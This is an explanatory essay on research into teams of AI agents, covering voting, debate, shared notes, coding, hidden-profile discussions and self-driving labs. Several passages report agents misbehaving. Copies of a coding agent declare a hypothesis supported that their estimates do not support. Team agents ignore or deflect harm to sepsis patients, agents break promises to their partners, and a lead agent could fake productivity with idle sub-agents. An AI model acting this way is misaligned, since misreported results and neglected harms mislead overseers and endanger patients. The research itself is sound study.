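Hong and Page had to assume that fifty clones of a problem-solver achieve no more than one does, because nobody can clone a person to test this. Researchers can easily test it with AI models by running one model many times on the same questions, replacing some of the copies with other models, and comparing the scores.

### Two mixed agents against sixteen copies

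Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, ran teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions, including school mathematics, formal logic, medicine and common sense. They used three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights). Agents in a team could run on different base models, receive different personas (instructions such as "You are a careful logician"), or both. Each team either took a majority vote or debated for four rounds.

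| Team | Best voting score at any team size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 65.5% | 16 |
| Copies with different personas | 66.0% | 8 |
| Different models | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 2 |

With voting, sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%, while two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%. Debate gave almost the same scores, 65.5% and 67.9% respectively.

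The comparison of two agents with sixteen is less impressive than it sounds. The scores for identical agents are averages over the three models, so a mixed team can beat them without beating the best of the three. Voting alone also can't improve a pair's accuracy, because when two agents disagree there is no majority, and picking one at random gives the average of their separate accuracies. The voting pair's advantage must therefore come from the personas, the tie-breaking rule or the choice of models. A pair uses only two of the three models and may have left out the weakest. The larger mixed teams are better evidence because their best score was 11 points above that of the copies, although the copies' score is again an average over the three models.

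Yang and her co-authors also measured how varied the agents' written reasoning was. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how many distinct directions the lists pointed in. The result is 1 if every answer paraphrases the same reasoning, and it equals the number of agents if the answers have nothing in common. On a set of science questions, voting teams of identical agents had a value of 1.20. Using different models raised it to only 1.25 but added 2.5 points of accuracy. Personas raised it to 1.35 but added only 0.2 points, so a team's reasoning can look more varied while its agents still get the same questions wrong.

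### Different models, same mistakes

Adding copies helped even less in a much larger test of numerical guesses. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. The 529 questions were Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy, and by 5.4% for the model that gained most. If each model's guesses had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

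The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so by the effective-number formula thirty copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Different models were only a little better, with an error correlation of 0.591, which makes thirty agents equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their answers were biased towards a million. This bias accounts for only about 17% of the error that a model's copies share. After the researchers removed it, different models still tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. The models may have learned from similar text, or some questions may mislead any reader. Mistakes in the answer key are not the main reason, because an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions.

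Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with the average for teams made of copies of each model, but the mixture was not reliably better than copies of its best member. The researchers then scored 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none significantly beat copies of the most accurate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The error of a five-model team depended almost entirely on its members' accuracy and hardly at all on how similar their errors were.

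These models were small, and they ran with extended reasoning turned off. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with stronger models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without access to the web. Gemini scored highest, at 0.905, while a majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

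At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is almost no evidence of how much the models know between them. Each question had four options, so at least one of fifteen blind guessers would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion by Manrique and colleagues that the group "knows" the answer but no voting rule can recover it.

The vote still beat eleven of the fifteen models and scored almost 10 points above their average of 0.746. It would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best, though Gemini alone did better. The Fermi mixtures also beat their average member but not the best model available. Yang's mixed teams look more successful partly because the study compared them with an average.

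### Copies that read each other's notes

Most of these agents worked on short questions and never saw each other's work. In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the agents research the same long question in parallel, with no assigned roles, and share what they learn as they go. Whenever an agent has filled a set amount of its context, a separate 9-billion-parameter model condenses the agent's work into a note on what it established, tried and ruled out. Other agents can read the notes and ask for details. The researchers trained the note-writing model with rewards for helping the agents succeed.

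On BrowseComp, a test that requires long chains of web searches to find a short answer, a single agent using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 36.0%. Two copies sharing notes scored 50.0%, and two other ways of organising several copies scored 44.5% and 45.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning, the single agent scored 34.0% and the pair sharing notes scored 41.0%, but the other two arrangements scored about 32%, worse than the single agent.

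The researchers then tried teams of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 copies on 100 BrowseComp questions. The average accuracy of each copy rose quickly at first and levelled off at about five copies. The team's pooled answer kept improving up to eight, whichever of several rules the team used to choose it. Each copy needed fewer searches because it could build on what others had found, yet the copies still followed different routes, so a larger team had more chances of finding the answer. It also found the right answer more often than it chose it. (On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so copies might stop improving at four or at seven.)

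Some of the gain over an ordinary agent may not come from teamwork. The notes also replace an agent's own older work in its context, which leaves it more room to continue, so a lone agent that kept such notes might do better too.

Hu and colleagues also built a mixed team by adding three other models to the Qwen agent one at a time. Every model did better in the team of four than alone. The weaker ones gained more than ten points and the strongest, Kimi K2.5, gained a few. This was better than in the voting tests, where weak members outvoted strong ones. A mixed team needed fewer agents than a team of copies to find the right answer as often. But Qwen was the weakest of the four models, scoring 36.0% alone against Kimi's 60.6%, so the additions made the team stronger as well as more varied.

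### Open-ended work

Variety is more valuable when a task has many good answers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can’t handle creative tasks* (2024) summarises a study in which five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 467 applicants for a master's degree did 13 creative tasks, such as writing a story or solving a social problem. The applicants had good reason to try hard. On average, the models ranked at the 46th percentile of the applicants. The researchers also pooled the answers and counted who had supplied the best ones. Ten answers from one model included as many of the top ideas as 8 to 10 people supplied, and every two further answers matched the contribution of one more person.

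Each extra answer from the models therefore kept adding about as much as half a person would. In a comparison with all 467 applicants, however, the models supplied only about a third of the ten best responses. David Stillwell, one of the researchers, thought models were unlikely to produce the most creative ideas in fields such as science, where thousands of people contribute. These models are now several generations old, so the ratio of answers to people is mainly of historical interest.

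*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the gains continue. It found that a model tends to repeat itself when it answers an open-ended question many times, and that different models often give very similar answers. A thousand answers may therefore contain far fewer than a thousand distinct ideas, though even ten can include a very good one.

Research methods seem to vary more. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reused a task in which 73 human teams had analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They gave it to 20 copies of Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and 20 copies of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. They recorded 174 choices for each statistical analysis, such as which countries to include, and scored the similarity of two analyses as the number of choices that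 both made divided by the number that at least one made.

| Group of 20 | Analyses run | Median similarity of two analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | about 0.45 |
| Codex | 359 | 0.70 |

By this measure, copies of Claude Code used methods as varied as those of separate human teams. Some of this variety is within each copy's work, because a copy that runs fifty analyses deliberately varies them to check whether the result holds. But the copies also made some of the same choices more often than the human teams did. Half of the Claude Code copies used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. The largest set of identical analyses had 18 members for Claude Code, 17 for Codex and 3 for the human teams.

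Varied methods did not protect against a bad instruction. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code copies that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although their numerical estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. A ministry that ran twenty copies to check one another could have had nearly all of them endorse a claim that the estimates did not support.

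### Ways to make agents differ

The easiest way to make copies of a model differ is to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models. The spread of the copies' guesses more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most, because the guesses were scattered more widely around the same wrong value.

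| What differed between agents | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised for all agents | Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi problems | Error changed by about 1% at most |
| Personas, one model | Yang and colleagues, voting | Best score 65.5% → 66.0% |
| Personas, mixed models | Yang and colleagues, voting | Best score 71.5% → 76.9% |
| Methods for breaking down the problem | Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi problems | Error 4.6% lower, possibly by chance |
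| Base models | Yang and colleagues, voting | Best score 65.5% → 71.5% |
| Base models | Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi problems | Error 6.6% lower than the members' own teams |

It isn't clear why personas helped mixed teams so much more than copies of one model. Instructions on how to work may be more reliable than personas. In the Fermi study, each agent in a mixed team received a different template for breaking the problem into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested six changes.

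In the same study, skipping one of the 28 layers of a small Qwen model produced a larger improvement, cutting team error by about 11% on 150 questions. This improvement didn't come from variety. Every copy skipped the same layer, so the copies were no less alike than before, but each was slightly more accurate.

Different tools should help if they give agents different information, but none of these studies varied tools between agents while keeping everything else the same. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, expects debate between agents to scale poorly unless they draw on independent models, tools or evidence. Bara's experiment with company memos is consistent with this, since reports on separate memos were far more useful than repeated readings of one. Giving every agent the same tool can make answers worse. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had agents list the factors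 in a Fermi problem and let a program multiply them, the share of answers wrong by more than a hundredfold rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The agents had chosen the wrong factors, which better arithmetic could not fix, and multiplying several bad guesses can produce a larger error than making one bad guess.

The effect of separate training is harder to judge, because models from different companies also differ in size, data and quality, and the results for mixed teams combine all of these. A cleaner test would fine-tune copies of one model on different material and compare them with the same number of unmodified copies. Trammell's expectation that developers will one day build agent teams more varied than human ones depends on how such a test would turn out.

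Discussion can remove whatever variety a team starts with. In the Fermi study, teams of five lost 93% of the spread in their guesses after two rounds of reading each other's, and on at least half of the questions three of the five agents gave exactly the same number. Their accuracy hardly improved, since one agent was wrong by a factor of about 190 on average, the average of five agents' guesses by about 178, and the five agents after debate by about 171. In a second set of runs, agents that revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

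### Speed or reach

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that more agents solve many problems faster (throughput) but add little to the difficulty of the problems they can solve (reach). He says that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems, and he says that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains than experiments have shown.

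He also mentions that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because experiments need their own chips, and a shortage of chips would limit the number of experiments however useful the agents were.

The controlled tests support Naam on copies that vote or average. But they cover a narrow range of conditions:

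| Study | Models | Largest team | Could the team check its answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Three small models from 2024 or earlier | 16 | No |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 open-weight models, mostly small, with extended reasoning off | 30 | No |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models, from weak ones to recent leaders | 15 | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Four mid-sized to large open-weight models | 8 | Partly, by searching the web |

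Results kept improving as teams grew in only one of the four studies, which was also the only one in which agents could check some of their work. None of the studies used the leading models of late 2026 or gave agents a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, although copies should help most when agents have one. Test scores also have to level off as they near 100%, even if the team could solve harder questions.

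Naam accepts that there is less data than he would like and that the picture may change, but one of his charts extends the curves to a billion agents, more than 30 million times the largest team in the table. Over such a distance, the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The chart measures each curve in units of its own gain from one agent to ten. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, a hundred agents gain 2 units and a billion gain 9. If output instead grows with the square root of the number of agents, a hundred gain 4.2 units and a billion gain about 14,600. Noisy scores from teams of up to 30 agents aren't enough to reliably distinguish between such curves.

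The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more favourable estimate. He found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could finish in half the time. In general, ten times as many agents achieved as much as one agent with 3 to 5 times as many tokens. That corresponds to a duplication exponent of 0.48 to 0.70, close to the range that Imas and colleagues cite. If the pattern held, a million agents would match one agent with about 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens. Clark concludes that agent teams could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

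Ord agrees with Naam that the main benefit is speed. Their estimates differ partly because Ord measures how much computing a team is worth, while Naam measures how much harder a problem it can solve. If each step up in difficulty takes ten times as many tokens, a million agents could be worth thousands of times the computing of one agent and still solve only slightly harder problems.

A perfect checker would not remove this limit if it could judge only finished answers. If a proof depends on a chain of 50:50 choices, for example, a billion copies would get only about 30 choices further than a single copy. The limit is much looser if the checker can test each step and the copies can share the steps that pass. Naam's conclusion about reach therefore depends on how far agents can break hard research into steps of that kind.

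## Experiments on whether agents can divide and combine work

Breaking a problem into steps creates extra work, because a team has to divide the job, share what its members know and fit the pieces together. Agents that all answer the same question and then vote can skip most of this work, but agents that build something together can't avoid it. Their results vary greatly with the task and the model.

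### Which jobs a team can split

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated as equals, and some did both. In "independent" teams, the agents never communicated, and the system simply joined their outputs. Every set-up had the same total computing budget, so each team member had less than an agent working alone.

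| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team had almost no effect on average. Financial analysis gained the most because it splits easily, with one agent reading a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps that must be done in order. An agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. Teams put one agent on the recipe and another on checking the inventory, which every agent could already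 see, and then used up their budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the software-repair and command-line tests, though the best teams did beat single agents at office tasks. The evidence for the rule is not strong, because the relevant term in their statistical model lost significance once they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. Even if the rule is right, teams could still be useful as models improve, because people can give harder tasks to models that pass 45% on today's.

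The fixed budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, matters more. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed at least 100,000 tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Messages quickly used up such a small budget, since doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns they took.

A company with plenty of chips may care more about what a team of agents can do with more computing power. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends helpers to search the web in parallel. A team of Claude Opus 4 leading several copies of the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own research test. For example, the team could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. But the team used nearly four times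 as many tokens as a single agent. On a separate web-research test, token use accounted for 80% of the differences in performance, so much of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens.

The lead agent also had to give precise instructions. When it asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", two helpers did the same work on current supply chains while another studied the car industry's problems in 2021. At the time, Anthropic thought most programming was a poor fit for such teams because it has fewer parts than research that agents can do separately.

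### Fitting the pieces together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether two agents could program together. The researchers gave the agents separate copies of the same program and asked each to add a different feature. The agents could send messages but could not see each other's code. The researchers then merged their changes and ran tests for both features. They had first written a joint solution themselves to make sure that one existed. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent that added both features.

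On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if every agent has to succeed. If agents succeed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two implies about 83% for each, so three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual decline was steeper, as Brooks's law would predict.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one failure, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In 42% of the 50 failures that Khatua and colleagues read closely, an agent ignored changes its partner had announced, and in another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The researchers suspect that training is partly to blame, because developers teach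 models to be wary of claims they cannot check, and an agent in a separate workspace cannot check its partner's claims.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team had a forum and a shared store of code. Agents could look at each other's code, as human programmers normally would, and they contributed through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team can merge into the main version.

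Teams using the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a much smaller share of their pull requests as the teams grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few of them. Agents often edited the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the work. Teams using the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only teams using Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, merged a high share while their agents also worked on each other's files.

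Keeping to separate files can be good engineering, but it becomes a problem when a change affects many parts at once, as changes to a large program often do.

The games were bad whichever model made them. They ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling controls, and were very hard to learn. It made little difference whether Anthropic told the agents to form their own teams, gave the teams set roles such as artistic direction and play testing, or put one agent in charge as chief executive. The share of merged changes therefore measures how well agents combined their work, but not its quality.

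Agents may combine their work better when the goal is clearer. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that could build Linux. Opus 4.6 was also one of the models that merged so little in the game test. A team can check whether a compiler works by running it, but no program can reliably test whether a game is fun.

Coordination is also easier when agents don't need each other's results. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The team using Mythos Preview found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. The team therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the separate agents about 310,000. But the separate agents were restricted to the core code, and about half of the team's flaws were elsewhere. Within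 the core code, the two approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A team also has to bring together what its members know. Psychologists test this with a "hidden profile", a decision in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option. The right option becomes clear only when members share the facts that only they know. In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), four agents choose among three places. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one that the others don't. For example, one agent knows that a fire is blocking the supply truck.

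In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of the 400 runs per model, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups failed because of the discussion rather than weak reasoning. *Systematic Failures* reached the same conclusion about groups of GPT-4.1 agents, which did not draw out the facts that only one member held.

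Human groups have the same difficulty, since their discussions also tend to dwell on what everyone already knows. Agents should be able to avoid it more easily. A company could make every agent write down all its facts before any of them states a preference, and then have one agent read the whole list. This would stop working if there were too much evidence for one agent to read, which is also when a team would be most useful.

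Simply teaching agents to trust each other more would make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A good team member has to believe a lone colleague who has an important fact and also notice when a lone colleague is wrong, and Mythos 5 did best at both.

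### Many agents with the same idea

Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, write that they don't know why Mythos 5 escaped the hidden-profile problem. They blame the other models' failures partly on a lack of diversity, and Anthropic's study has some striking examples:

- In an early version of the game test, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch of the code with exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
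- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. They could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.
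- Agents sharing a computer system all flooded it with automatic requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Duplicate projects waste more work than duplicate branch names, which are easy to fix. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of users can share one, so a second self-hosting compiler adds almost nothing. The queue shows how a reasonable choice for one agent can be disastrous when every agent makes it. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. A coordinator could also assign different projects, but it would have to think of enough of them.

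Azhar and Warren's other explanation is that agents lack the institutions that help human groups, such as reputations and protection for a lone dissenter. *TerraLingua* (2026) explores whether agents might build institutions for themselves. Its agents live in a simulated world where they gather food, reproduce and die. They can also write texts that outlast them, which later agents can read and change.

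A separate AI observer, which could not affect the world, analysed what happened. It identified cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and families of texts that developed from earlier ones. This looks like the start of the cumulative culture that Henrich describes in people. But language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human societies, so the agents may have been reproducing familiar institutions. The agents also had no set task, so the experiment can't show whether their institutions would help them do useful work.

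### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Agents that each do their own part well can still produce a bad result if nobody looks at the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had eight coders and a manager who divided the program into eight parts.

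The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Within that budget, the program could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much to compromise on each.

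Teams tended to catch fewer sepsis cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap was not always larger for stronger models. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

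To find out what went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams were less likely to do each of these things. They often ignored a problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

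Several remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work and telling every coder to take responsibility for safety. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, and letting that coder change any file, worked better and raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points, enough to match or beat a single agent. The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts, since it did not lead them to test the whole program more often.

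*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), found that a team can get more done than one agent while behaving less as its developer intended. Neglect of this kind could affect anything that depends on the whole product, such as its speed or ease of use. Putting someone in charge isn't always enough, as Anthropic's game test showed. The chief executives in that test, unlike the safety lead, had no clear target to check against.

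### Training agents to work together

In most of these experiments, people wrote the instructions that organised the agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this is temporary. Users once had to tell models to "think step by step", until developers trained models to do so unprompted. Developers could similarly train whole teams of agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding the combined result. The agents could then learn how many helpers to start, how to divide a job and when to send a message. Epoch AI accepts that teams cost more and gain little on tasks whose parts need a lot of shared context, but thinks that most economically valuable work can be split.

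Some developers have begun training agents to work together. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents. A lead agent could look productive by starting many sub-agents that achieve nothing, so the training penalised parallel work that made no real progress. *CoRe-Code* (Dou and Zhao, 2026) trained coding agents with different roles to work together, and these agents outperformed a wide range of other teams and training methods.

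Evidence also suggests that cooperation is partly a separate skill from general ability. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in economic games that reward cooperation. Models that coordinated on high effort in the games also wrote more accurate scientific reports when working in teams. Size and general ability only partly explained which models cooperated well, so making a model more capable may not be enough to make it a good team member.

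But special training may not always be necessary, and some kinds can backfire. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves develop habits, such as always passing on the left, that confuse partners who learned differently. In one kitchen, such programs averaged 145 points with their usual partner and −81 with a partner from a separate training run.

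Chirra and colleagues asked general-purpose models to write a program for playing the game, and the models could test their program only by pairing it with itself. In the same kitchen, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 161 when paired with copies of themselves and 155 when paired with programs that the model had written in separate sessions. The tendency to think alike probably helps, because two copies that would choose the same branch name may also choose the same side to pass on. It can't be the whole explanation, since programs by different companies' models also worked well together.

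An earlier study found that models such as GPT-5.2 were poor at this, even in simple games. However, those models had to write each program in one attempt, while Chirra's could test and revise theirs, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. A two-player game with known rules is also far simpler than a large software project. Agents may be making similar progress on bigger jobs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with general tools and a shared database, whereas an earlier team had relied on a platform called Prove2Me.

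Newer models seem to coordinate better, but the improvement is uneven. Mythos 5 was far ahead in the hidden-profile test, but the earlier Mythos Preview had the worst sepsis teams. Sonnet 5, from one of Anthropic's cheaper lines, also shared code better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not come automatically with intelligence. Its study doesn't explain why Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 coordinated better, so their results don't show whether training in teamwork made the difference.

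Kim's and Khatua's studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the models' failures are weak evidence about what current models can do together. Estimates of the duplication exponent for teams of agents, roughly 0.5 to 0.7, call for the same caution because they partly reflect how badly particular models coordinated. A new generation of models could change them within months.

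## What agents without bodies must get from the physical world

A new generation of models may be better at sharing information among its copies, but it can't supply information that nobody has recorded. A million people spread across a country gather such information all the time by running tests, getting better at their jobs and noticing that a bridge is closed. The same number of copies in a data centre get it only if a person or a machine sends it to them.

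### Experiments, skill and local facts

Some knowledge comes only from trying something and seeing what happens. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* mentions that the malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials. Researchers could design a promising vaccine on paper, but they had to vaccinate people and wait to find out how well it protected them.

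Other knowledge is practical skill that people can't fully put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on the tilt of the bicycle and the square of its speed. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. The mirror-makers at Zeiss rely on such skill, and Inference Magazine says chip researchers often pass theirs from master to apprentice.

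Friedrich Hayek was more interested in facts about a particular time and place. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper has to know which ship has space this week, and next week that fact is worthless. Such facts can be mundane. Dourado's explanation of the essay, also titled *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of Dourado needing a new holder for a road-toll tag. Hayek argued that official statistics don't capture this kind of knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

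### One stock of records

A human population gets more of this knowledge as it grows, because each extra person is somewhere different. If a million nurses each see twenty patients a day, they make twenty million observations, and a few will be of something no textbook describes. But a million copies of a medical model all start with the same textbooks, and extra readers of a source can't produce evidence that the source doesn't contain, according to Bara's "no-minting" result.

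The argument is strongest when a model finishes training, and weakens as copies start work in different places and receive different information. A copy that handles bookings for a haulage firm soon learns which lorries are running half empty. Hayek's argument might even favour agents used in this way. He wanted decisions left to the person on the spot, not to a central board that collected everyone's knowledge and issued orders, and a company could place a copy wherever such decisions are made.

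A copy of an agent working at a haulage firm has only the information that reaches it as text, pictures or readings. If a driver notices that a customer's loading bay floods when it rains and never mentions it, the copy won't have that information. So the number of observations the agents receive depends on how many people, sensors and instruments report to them, and starting more copies doesn't increase it.

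### AI in the laboratory

Agents without bodies can still request new observations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a "self-driving" laboratory, in which a program repeatedly interprets the results so far, chooses the next experiment and has automated equipment run it. Several recent projects have used language models in this cycle.

In the simplest arrangement, people do the physical work for the model. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes a project in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a procedure for molecular cloning, which copies pieces of DNA. Scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio carried out the changes and told the model the results. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology*, the model came up with an enzyme mechanism that nobody had explored before.

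Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a larger project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells rather than living cells. Over six months, robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks tested 36,000 mixtures on 580 plastic plates. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram for the best published recipe.

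GPT-5 wasn't responsible for all of that reduction. The published recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams, while the new one yielded 3.04 grams. At the old cost per litre, the higher yield alone would have cut the cost to about $551 a gram. Most of the remaining $129-a-gram reduction came from using less cell extract and DNA, but the laboratory used standard amounts of both, whatever else GPT-5 chose to include. People also improved the extract and the DNA halfway through, which probably raised the yield. The comparison is also with the other laboratory's published figure rather than with its recipe made from Ginkgo's improved ingredients.

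Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also fixed problems that GPT-5 could detect only through the data. Early on, identical mixtures gave very different results, and staff got the robots to dispense some of the liquids more accurately. GPT-5 made bad mistakes on only two of the 480 plates in the main rounds, but one of its designs called for a negative amount of water. Scientific American reports that the technicians ran it anyway, with a slightly larger total volume.

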